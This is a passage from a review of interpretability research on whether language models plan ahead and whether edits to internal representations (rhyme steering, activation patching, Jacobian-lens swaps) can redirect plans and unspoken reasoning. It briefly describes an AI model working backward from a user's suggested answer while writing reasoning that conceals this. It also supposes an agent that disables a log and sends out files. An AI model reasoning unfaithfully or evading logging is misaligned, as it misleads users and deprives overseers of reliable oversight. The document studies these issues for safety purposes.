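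Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out a different test, which starts from text that a model has already written. They use features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the same activations it receives. Call the next token yₙ and a later one yₘ. A feature counts as part of a plan for yₘ if it meets two criteria:

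- **Future-token encoding.** The direction in which the feature writes has yₘ among the tokens it promotes most.
- **Precursor influence.** The researchers subtract a multiple of that direction at an earlier position and let the model write the rest again. The next token yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears from the text.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes yₘ but affects it only just before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" if yₘ was already in the prompt or the edit produced nonsense.

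They applied the test to Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weights model from Google. Given the first line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria. Those that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this strategy in Claude. It produced a good rhyme in Gemma without a plan, so a successful rhyme is not evidence of planning.

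The model did appear to plan in some programming tasks, where suppressing certain features changed the program's method as well as a word. In one task, the model had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second item. The correct code has a comma after the list's name, then an instruction containing the number 1, which is Python's index for the second item. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead, and the function failed its test. In another task, the model had to write a program that arranges digits into the largest possible number. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort", the model wrote a program that returned only the largest single digit, such as 3 instead of 321.

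Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planning tasks would have been about 1 per cent. But the planning tasks may just be harder. The base model also had plans, some of them bad. For one formula, it represented both a correct and a wrong continuation, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the right answer.

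### Where the two definitions disagree

The definitions overlap, but they would not pick out the same plans:

| Case | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Accountant" and "an" in Qwen-3 14B | A plan | Not a plan on a literal reading, since no token lies between the two words |
| "Rabbit" in Claude's couplet | A plan | Probably a plan |
| Rhyme sounds in Qwen-3's couplets | Forward planning only | Unclear, since a sound need not promote one particular word |
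| "1" in Gemma's sorting code | Probably a plan, if it passes the frozen-feature test | A plan |

The first disagreement seems to be an accident of wording, because Nainani and colleagues intend their criteria to work at any distance. The important difference is that precursor influence requires only that the intermediate words change, whereas backward planning requires them to change in a way that suits the planned word. Qwen-3's couplets show that an edit can change the intermediate words without making them suit the planned word.

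Under the test of precursor influence, a side effect can also look like a plan. A model reads each word it writes, so changing one word can change everything after it. In the sorting task, the features for "1" might have supported the comma for an unrelated reason. Once the comma was gone and the bracket closed, there was no place left for a "1". One check would be to put the comma back by hand while still suppressing the features. If the model then wrote "1", the edit had removed only the comma, not the plan.

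Nainani and colleagues' criteria are easier to apply to ordinary text because they don't need a task designed so that one word requires another. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are harder to test but better at ruling out a push towards one word, particularly with the frozen-feature control.

### How much control a safety use needs

Whether forward control is enough depends on which part of a plan is harmful. If an AI agent is about to email a password to a stranger after a series of harmless steps, changing the last step would be enough. But an output-level check could also catch the password before the email goes out, so editing the plan is less useful in this case.

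Suppose the agent switches off a log, copies some files, and then sends them. An edit that changed only the final step would leave the log off and the files copied. Editing the representation of the final step would prevent this only if that representation caused the earlier steps, so that changing it changed them too. This is backward planning, and there is less evidence for it. The evidence is strongest for the choice of a single function word before a noun.

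Qwen-3's couplets suggest another reason to want more than forward control. After Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering, the 14B model usually finished the altered lines with the original rhyme. An agent whose final step had been edited might likewise return to its original aim if the edit lapsed, with its preparation already done. This extrapolates from poems, and neither team tested a harmful plan. But it suggests that anyone proposing such an edit as a safeguard should check whether the new steps lead to a different outcome, not just whether they differ from the old ones.

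## Where in the text and the network an edit takes hold

An edit can target the right plan and still fail if it is made at the wrong token position or layer. A planning site is the token position and layers at which editing a plan changes later text. An edit reaches later words only through the attention heads that read from the edited position. If the only such head is in layer 30, an edit at layer 10 will reach it unless the layers in between cancel the edit, but an edit at layer 31 is too late to affect it.

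The model computes the next word directly from the vector at the newest position, so an edit there can raise a word's score without any attention head carrying the change to another position. This makes the next word easiest to change there, but such an edit is a poor test of whether the model has a plan.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the edit that replaced "rabbit" with "green" worked only at the newline between the two lines of the couplet. Three later studies looked for the same site in open-weights models and together found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two of those models.

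### The last word of the first line

Maar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the study with the most models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, on 1,050 first lines of verse from ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring"). For each rhyme family, they computed the edit from 85 lines and tested it on the other 20.

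To move a couplet from family 1 to family 2, they added this vector to the residual stream at a single token:

s = m (x̄₂ − x̄₁)

Here x̄₁ is the average activation at the chosen layer and position over the 85 lines of family 1, and x̄₂ is the same average for family 2. The lines in each family cover many subjects, so averaging removes most of the subject matter and the difference mainly represents the rhyme. The researchers set m to 1.5 because values slightly above 1 gave more consistent results. (Their printed formula has sums instead of averages, but they describe averages, and sums would make the vector 85 times as long.)

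For example, after the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the target rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed, except in those weakest at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering had the largest effect in each model, so steering at an arbitrary layer and position would probably work less well.

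The words before the rhyme also adapted to the edit. Steered lines scored close to unsteered ones in the fill-in test described earlier. In that test, a model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to supply a word like "trick".

Ma and Rui found a similar result for the last word using activation patching in 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts with different rhyme words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They ran each model on the first prompt, replaced the activations at the last word with those from the second, and counted how many completions rhymed with "fear". When they replaced the activations in every layer at once, between 37 and 90 per cent of completions took the new rhyme in all but the two smallest Qwen3 models. They ran controls in two models, replacing the activations with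 zeros or with those from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared in these controls, so the effect depends on which word the activations came from.

However, these edits may not change a plan. The last word of the first line is part of the prompt, and in the lowest layers its activation mostly encodes which word it is. Several of the successful patches that Ma and Rui print are at layers 0, 1 and 2. Such a patch is close to rewriting the prompt so that the first line ends in "fear". A model could then rhyme correctly without planning, by attending to that word when it reaches the end of the second line. The fill-in test suggests that models do somewhat more than this, since the words before the rhyme also point towards it.

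The best place to edit was less clear in Maar and colleagues' question-answering experiments. They wrote 500 questions for 20 answer nouns and steered at the question mark or a token next to it. The best position was usually the word before the question mark. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question about that noun would have. The researchers think the model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers. If so, an edit at one of them leaves the rest in place.

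They also tried a question where the number comes several words into the reply: "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The normal answer begins "Now there are 3". When they steered Gemma3 27B at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number by some route other than the verb. This example was a favourable one, since steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of cases across the test set.

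### The newline

Editing a newline is more informative than editing a rhyme word because a newline has no sound of its own. If the edit changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to the newline and used it later.

Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in only two of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and it worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. It was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. The researchers suggest that some of the information about the rhyme goes straight from the last word to the second line, bypassing the newline. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked its attention to either position alone, and did badly only when they blocked both. An edit at one position can therefore fail because the model recovers the original rhyme from the other.

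In Gemma2 9B, a sparse-autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on those words and on the newline after the first line of a couplet. It was not active on the newline after the second line, where the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on newlines, and steering at the newline did not work in that model.

In the Gemma models, the newline seems to carry a rhyme sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word, as in Claude's "rabbit" couplet, may develop only in larger models.

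Ma and Rui patched the newline in every layer of 14 models. Gemma-3-27B took the new rhyme in 67 per cent of completions, but the other 13 models, which included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in at most 7 per cent. Probe results alone would have suggested that many more models use the newline. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word, the newline's advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion, and it was clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models too.

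Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, one layer at a time. In the lower layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, which they call a handoff. The effect of patching the newline peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. The sample was small, with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions for each, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. But the same handoff appeared when they steered with average differences, with success rates of 85 to 95 per cent at the newline between layers 30 and 40.

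Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the model with only the last word changed, saved these heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted just those outputs into an ordinary run. This changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, nearly as many as replacing the newline's whole vector at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect. The five heads apparently copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline, after which changing the last word has little effect on the rhyme.

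This order matches Claude's attribution graph, in which features on the last word of the first line fed features on the newline. How information then moves from the newline to the second line is less well understood, but Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry it. In four couplets, replacing only these heads' outputs with those from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on next-token scores.

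### Edits that reach only the next word

In smaller models, an edit at the newline can have a strong effect and still miss the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open-weights models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven pairings with open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). He divided the result from Claude into three claims: that the edit works at a single position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there.

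He worked on a single consumer graphics card and had no tools for drawing attribution graphs with these CLTs at that scale, so he chose features by the words they promote. This limits what the experiments can show, because a feature that promotes a word may not represent that word as a plan.

The first set of poems stopped just before the rhyme word. One ended with "She wandered in the dark about," and the unfinished line "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", injected a feature for "around", and tried the edit at each token in turn. In each of the seven pairings, the edit had an effect at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six pairings and the token before it in the other, never the newline. Even there, the edit made the injected word likely in only two pairings, raising its probability to 48 per cent in Gemma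 2 2B and 85 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other five, the probability stayed below 1 per cent.

A reviewer pointed out that the last token may be where any such feature has the most influence, since the model computes the next word from it. Jacopin tested this on three pairings by injecting random features. In 25 of 30 trials, the random feature raised the probability of its favoured word most when injected at the last token. The position of the effect is therefore weak evidence about rhyme. Its size is more informative, because no random feature raised its word's probability above 0.3 per cent. Jacopin also found that the features he meant to suppress were already inactive at the last token, so "suppressing" them there removed nothing and only added a second push.

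These poems also left the model nothing to plan, because the next word was the rhyme. Jacopin therefore cut the prompt at the newline after the third line and let the model write the whole fourth line, which is closer to the original experiment. He ran this test on four pairings and sampled 8,640 lines.

With one of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the edit at the newline made the injected word "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. Without the edit, "around" never came first. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," still fits the poem's rhyme. Across all four pairings, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and came first in 1,540 of them.

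The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme family rose slightly in this case, from 21 to 38 of 720. But some of those lines ended in "around" itself. When Jacopin excluded them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. He also tried stricter counts that also excluded lines with "around" earlier in them. These fell under steering, but the fall is hard to interpret because nearly every steered line began with "around" and was therefore excluded. The safer conclusion is that the edit had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The test would have missed a very small effect, but not one close to the 70 per cent success rate in Claude.

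His last experiment, which did not use features, took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each. He replaced the newline's whole residual stream in one poem, at every layer, with the newline's residual stream from the other. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 new lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that is again within the range of chance. The two newline vectors differed, so they held some information about the preceding word, but it had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

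This patch is stronger evidence than the feature edits because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. But it covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on poems of this form. Jacopin also did not patch the last word of the third line as a control. If that had changed the rhyme, it would have confirmed that the method could detect a site in the tested model when there was one.

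Jacopin thinks the results limit the finding in Claude but don't refute it. In models of this size, with these transcoders, the edits work only next to the word they change. He considers three explanations: planning at the newline may need a larger model, the features may have missed a plan, or the models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The patching result counts against the second, but he treats the third as an inference from a lack of evidence.

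These experiments also correct an earlier claim of replication. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, preprint, April 2026) presented the results from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the planning site in Claude. According to the July revision, the site in these models was the last token of the prompt, and the newline had no causal effect. Jacopin had reproduced an effect confined to one position, but at a different position than in Claude.

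### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Model size | Position edited | Kind of edit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | Each token in turn | Suppressing and injecting word features | Probability that the last word changes | Effect only at the newline |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8B and 14B | End of the first line | Suppressing and injecting rhyme-sound features | Exact rhyme with the new sound | About 40% |
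| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line | Adding an average difference | Lines in the target rhyme family | Close to the normal rhyming rate in most models |
| Maar and colleagues | The same 23 models | Newline | Adding an average difference | Lines in the target rhyme family | Pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line | Patching every layer | Lines with the other prompt's rhyme | 37 to 90%, except in the two smallest Qwen3 models |
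| Ma and Rui | The same 14 models | Newline | Patching every layer | Lines with the other prompt's rhyme | 67% in Gemma-3-27B, at most 7% elsewhere |
| Jacopin | Seven pairings, 0.6B to 2.6B | Each token in turn | Suppressing and injecting word features | Probability of the injected word | Effect only at or next to the last token, large in two pairings |
| Jacopin | Four pairings, 0.6B to 2.6B | Newline, before the model writes the line | Suppressing and injecting word features | First word and rhyme of the new line | First word changed in 703 of 720 lines in one pairing, with no detectable change of rhyme in any |
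| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Newline | Patching every layer | Lines with the other poem's rhyme | 11 of 1,260, against 4 without the patch |

Some apparent conflicts come from differences in method. Ma and Rui report an active site at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B, while Maar and colleagues also report one in Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma-2 model, so both findings can be right.

The results for the last word of a line also depend on the kind of edit. When Jacopin tried his feature edit at different positions in a poem in Llama 3.2 1B, it had no effect at the last word of the third line. When Ma and Rui patched the whole activation at a line's last word in a Llama-3 model of the same size, 59 per cent of completions used the new rhyme. The prompts were different, but the more likely reason is that a whole activation includes information about the word's sound, whereas Jacopin's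 features mainly promote one word as output. The position sweep in Claude also used word features, so it doesn't rule out that a different edit at the last word of the first line would have changed the rhyme.

Results also conflict for steering with average differences. Jacopin's April preprint reported that this method almost never produced the target rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and he later tried it on three of the models that Maar and colleagues had used. It reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B rhymed from 60 to 30 per cent, but made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. In the later test, he edited the last token of the prompt at a layer four-fifths of the way up each network. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and usually had most success at the last word of the first line, in lower layers. This difference in location could explain much of the disagreement, although the length of the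 steering vector also varies greatly between models.

The variation between models at the newline looks real, because it appears with both steering and patching. Both methods work there in Gemma-3-27B and have almost no effect there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Size alone cannot explain this, since Gemma2 9B has a newline site and Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not. Jacopin's suggestion that a model must be larger to have this site may still be right for the smallest models, but a large model can also rhyme well without using the newline. Ma and Rui do not settle whether architecture or training is the cause.

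Researchers also disagree about what counts as a planning site. Maar and colleagues treat the last word of the first line as a place where models represent a planned rhyme. Ma and Rui describe most of the same model families as using the rhyme word throughout the second line, and describe a handoff only in Gemma-3-27B. The difference matters for plan-level intervention because if an edit only changes the model's record of a word in the prompt, a developer could get the same result by changing the prompt. A harmful plan that the model formed by itself might have no such word to change.

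For now, anyone who wants to edit plans in a new model has to find where edits work by testing them in that model. Probing would have suggested the newline in Llama-3.1-70B, where edits do almost nothing. The test also has to measure the planned content itself, because Jacopin's newline edit in Gemma 2 2B changed the start of nearly every line without changing how the line ended.

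## Changing an intermediate step of unspoken reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model takes the same step internally, researchers should be able to change its answer by editing its internal representation of Texas.

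A plan such as "rabbit" is something the model goes on to write, whereas an intermediate step such as "Texas" only has to help produce the answer. The model can also take every step while computing a single token, with "Texas" in lower layers and "Austin" in higher ones. It then writes no words in between that could change in response to an edit, so the edit can't provide evidence of backward planning. The edit can still show whether unspoken reasoning responds to editing, which would matter if a harmful plan depended on conclusions the model never wrote down.

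### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model takes two steps or has memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Their attribution graph suggested that it does some of both. On one path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Another path ran from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

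The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The answer therefore depended on two separable pieces of information, the state and the request for a capital.

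To swap the state, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". As with "green" in the couplet, general damage is unlikely to explain such a specific answer. The edit did not target the Dallas features, so the shortcut presumably still promoted "Austin", but the edited path outweighed it.

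Swapping in places that are not US states took stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. The swap also does not show whether the California features raise the score of "Sacramento" directly, as the "accountant" features might have done with "an". The suppression results are evidence against a purely direct effect, because the answer also depended on the features for capitals. Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test would be a better check.

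### A sum and a suggested answer

The same kind of edit can change a step of arithmetic. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 1995 as the year in a citation to the 36th volume of a journal. The text contained no explicit sum, but the model used the same features it uses in 36 + 59 for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

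Unspoken steps can also run in the opposite direction to a model's written reasoning. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model cannot readily compute this cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 traced back to the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had apparently divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer. Someone checking only the output would see each line follow from the one before, with no sign of the division.

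### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word

These edits relied on a compute-intensive CLT, and the researchers had to analyse a second prompt to find the features for California. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool that needs less compute, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which supplies a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. The title refers to a neuroscience theory of conscious access, but the reasoning experiments do not depend on that comparison.

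The method starts with a small change to the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t. Passing through the remaining layers, the change alters the final layer's vector at the same position and, through attention, at later positions t′. Each entry of the Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with one entry of h_ℓ,t. For example, if raising entry 1 of h_ℓ,t by 0.01 raises entry 2 of the final vector by 0.03, the corresponding matrix entry is 3.

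The next step is to average these matrices over source positions, over the same and later target positions, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Averaging over contexts separates a model's general readiness to say a word from how it uses that word in one prompt. In a question about legs, a nudge along a direction for "spider" may raise the score of "eight", but it will seldom do so elsewhere. The same nudge should raise the score of "spider" in many contexts, so the average mostly reflects the link to "spider".

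To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual conversion into probabilities:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates, which works less well in earlier layers.

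Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation can be built from them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and tracked the next token in the last few, with the content of interest in the layers between.

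A readout does not show whether a word is an intermediate step or a plan. "Spider" could be a step towards writing the number of legs a spider has, or a word the model plans to write two lines later.

### Exchanging two concepts

Researchers can steer along a J-lens vector or ablate it, but most of the reasoning experiments use a swap. Let v_s be the vector for the concept to remove and v_t the vector for its replacement, and let V be the matrix with these two as columns. The swap is

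h ← h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying it to h gives the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best reproduce h, and σ swaps those two amounts.

Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 0.5, 2). Then c = (3, 0.5) and σ(c) = (0.5, 3), so the edit adds (−2.5, 2.5, 0) and h becomes (0.5, 3, 2). The third entry, which belongs to neither concept, stays the same. The researchers sometimes double the edit, which here would give (−2, 5.5, 2). This goes beyond swapping the two coefficients, because it makes the original concept's coefficient negative.

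Real J-lens vectors are rarely at right angles. If v_t were (0.6, 0.8, 0), it would point partly along v_s, and the size of h along each vector (3 and 2.2) would count the overlap twice. The pseudoinverse gives c = (2.625, 0.625), because 2.625 v_s + 0.625 v_t reproduces the first two entries of h exactly. After the exchange, h is (2.2, 2.1, 2). If we had swapped 3 and 2.2 instead, h would have become (2.68, 1.14, 2), which still contains more of the original concept than of the replacement. The correct swap changes h less than before because the two vectors overlap substantially.

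The formula also implies that a swap does little when the two amounts are already similar. If a model uses "spider" but represents it mostly in some other direction, c_s will be small and the swap will have little effect. In one set of experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was weakly present in the lens.

### What Claude reports it was thinking of

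In the simplest test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model chose soccer, and "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before it answered. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position, the model named rugby.

The researchers repeated this over fourteen categories, using replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping J-lens vectors moved the replacement into the top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials. To test whether other representations of a concept would work as well, the researchers recorded the model's activations before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder.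 At equal strength, swaps along the J-space part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps along the remainder.

This result is less surprising than the contrast makes it seem. The researchers built the lens from directions that make the model output particular words, so those directions should be effective at changing which word it outputs. The threshold is also lenient, since a word can be in the top five without being the one the model writes.

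Another experiment gives better evidence that injecting a vector does more than make the model likelier to write a particular word. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported what it had detected, but it did not write the word earlier in its reply.

### Redirecting silent reasoning

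Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts where the answer depends on a concept that the model does not write. They first checked that the concept appeared in the readout, then swapped it for another at all token positions. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the most likely answer from 8 to 6.

Swaps also worked when the intermediate step was not a fact. One prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It then asked the model to consider repeating or switching its choice and answer with one letter. Both versions of the prompt named both options, but words related to repeating were prominent in the readout for the happy version, and words related to switching for the sad one. When the researchers swapped these two sets of words, the answer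 flipped in both versions. For a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", they replaced the English words "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate step with "long" and "longer", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

One of the examples involves a plan. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended its couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was in the readout at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending, as backward planning requires, but the evidence is only one word in one couplet.

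The researchers measured how often swaps work on 50 two-step factual questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer matching the replacement became the most likely output in 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, chance could account for the gap between Haiku and the larger models.

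A swap could succeed only because the vectors for the intermediate and the answer overlap. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", exchanging the animals also exchanges some of the answer. To test for this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer itself across layers in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate worked only through an overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier at the median, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

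They built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. The J-space part of these vectors typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table compares the results with those of the report test.

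| What the researchers swapped | Report: replacement in the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first (90 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separate concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |

The 28 per cent is too large to ignore, although most of it disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The small J-space part was still more than twice as effective as the rest of the vector.

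When a model reasons through several steps, the intermediate results can appear at successive layers. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the last token, 21 ranked first in the readout about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In activation patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer. If each step occupies its own narrow band of layers, an edit to an intermediate result has to come before the model uses that result.

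### Behaviour that the edit does not reach

A model can use the same information through more than one internal route. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that did not name the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout in every case, so its presence there did not show that a task depended on it.

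Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, the model must track how many characters fit on a line. In one example it reported a length of 46, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties changed this to 65. When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke the line when it was just continuing the text, and no numbers appeared in the readout then.

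The researchers call the unaffected tasks automatic, and say they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. They say a misaligned behaviour might also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. Editing the matching J-lens vector might then change what the model reported about the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise hold internally. If so, editing the internal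 step has less influence on a model that reasons at length in text, but there is more text for an output-level check to examine.

### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". More abstract ideas may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limitation explains some of their failed swaps. One test applied the same swap to several questions about a country, month, animal or number, and number words gave the poorest results. The test succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

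The same method can find different concepts in different models because their vocabularies differ. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* points out that Chinese tokens carry more meaning per character, so the lens can find more complex concepts in Alibaba's Qwen models. For example, tokens that mean "what does this mean" tend to be active on ambiguous sentences in these models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to extend such lenses beyond single tokens.

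The readout is also a flat list, so if it contained "Alice", "Bob" and "pay", it would not show who was paying whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that models may bind concepts together in ways the lens cannot detect. This is a serious limitation for plans, because whether a plan is harmful can depend on the order of its steps and each person's role.

Even for single words, the lens is an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as a first-order approximation of the rest of the network, which describes the effect of small changes. A swap is often a large change, and its effect need not be proportional to that of a small one. The paper's proposed correction makes the lens better at reading intermediate concepts, but does not necessarily make edits more reliable. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues,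 2026) shows that the lens favours what it calls coherent features, roughly the directions along which a small disturbance grows most and keeps a consistent form. A model could also reason with features that the lens is less likely to find because they lack this property.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic released code with the study and arranged a public demonstration on open-weights models (*A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic, 2026). It also invited outside experts to comment before publication. Their responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), include a review by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He found the evidence for an internal working memory persuasive and the swaps of unspoken steps especially compelling.

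Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 short prompts, and Nanda says ten work nearly as well as a thousand. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The multilingual swaps replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments did not. Nanda says these failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to the model being less capable.

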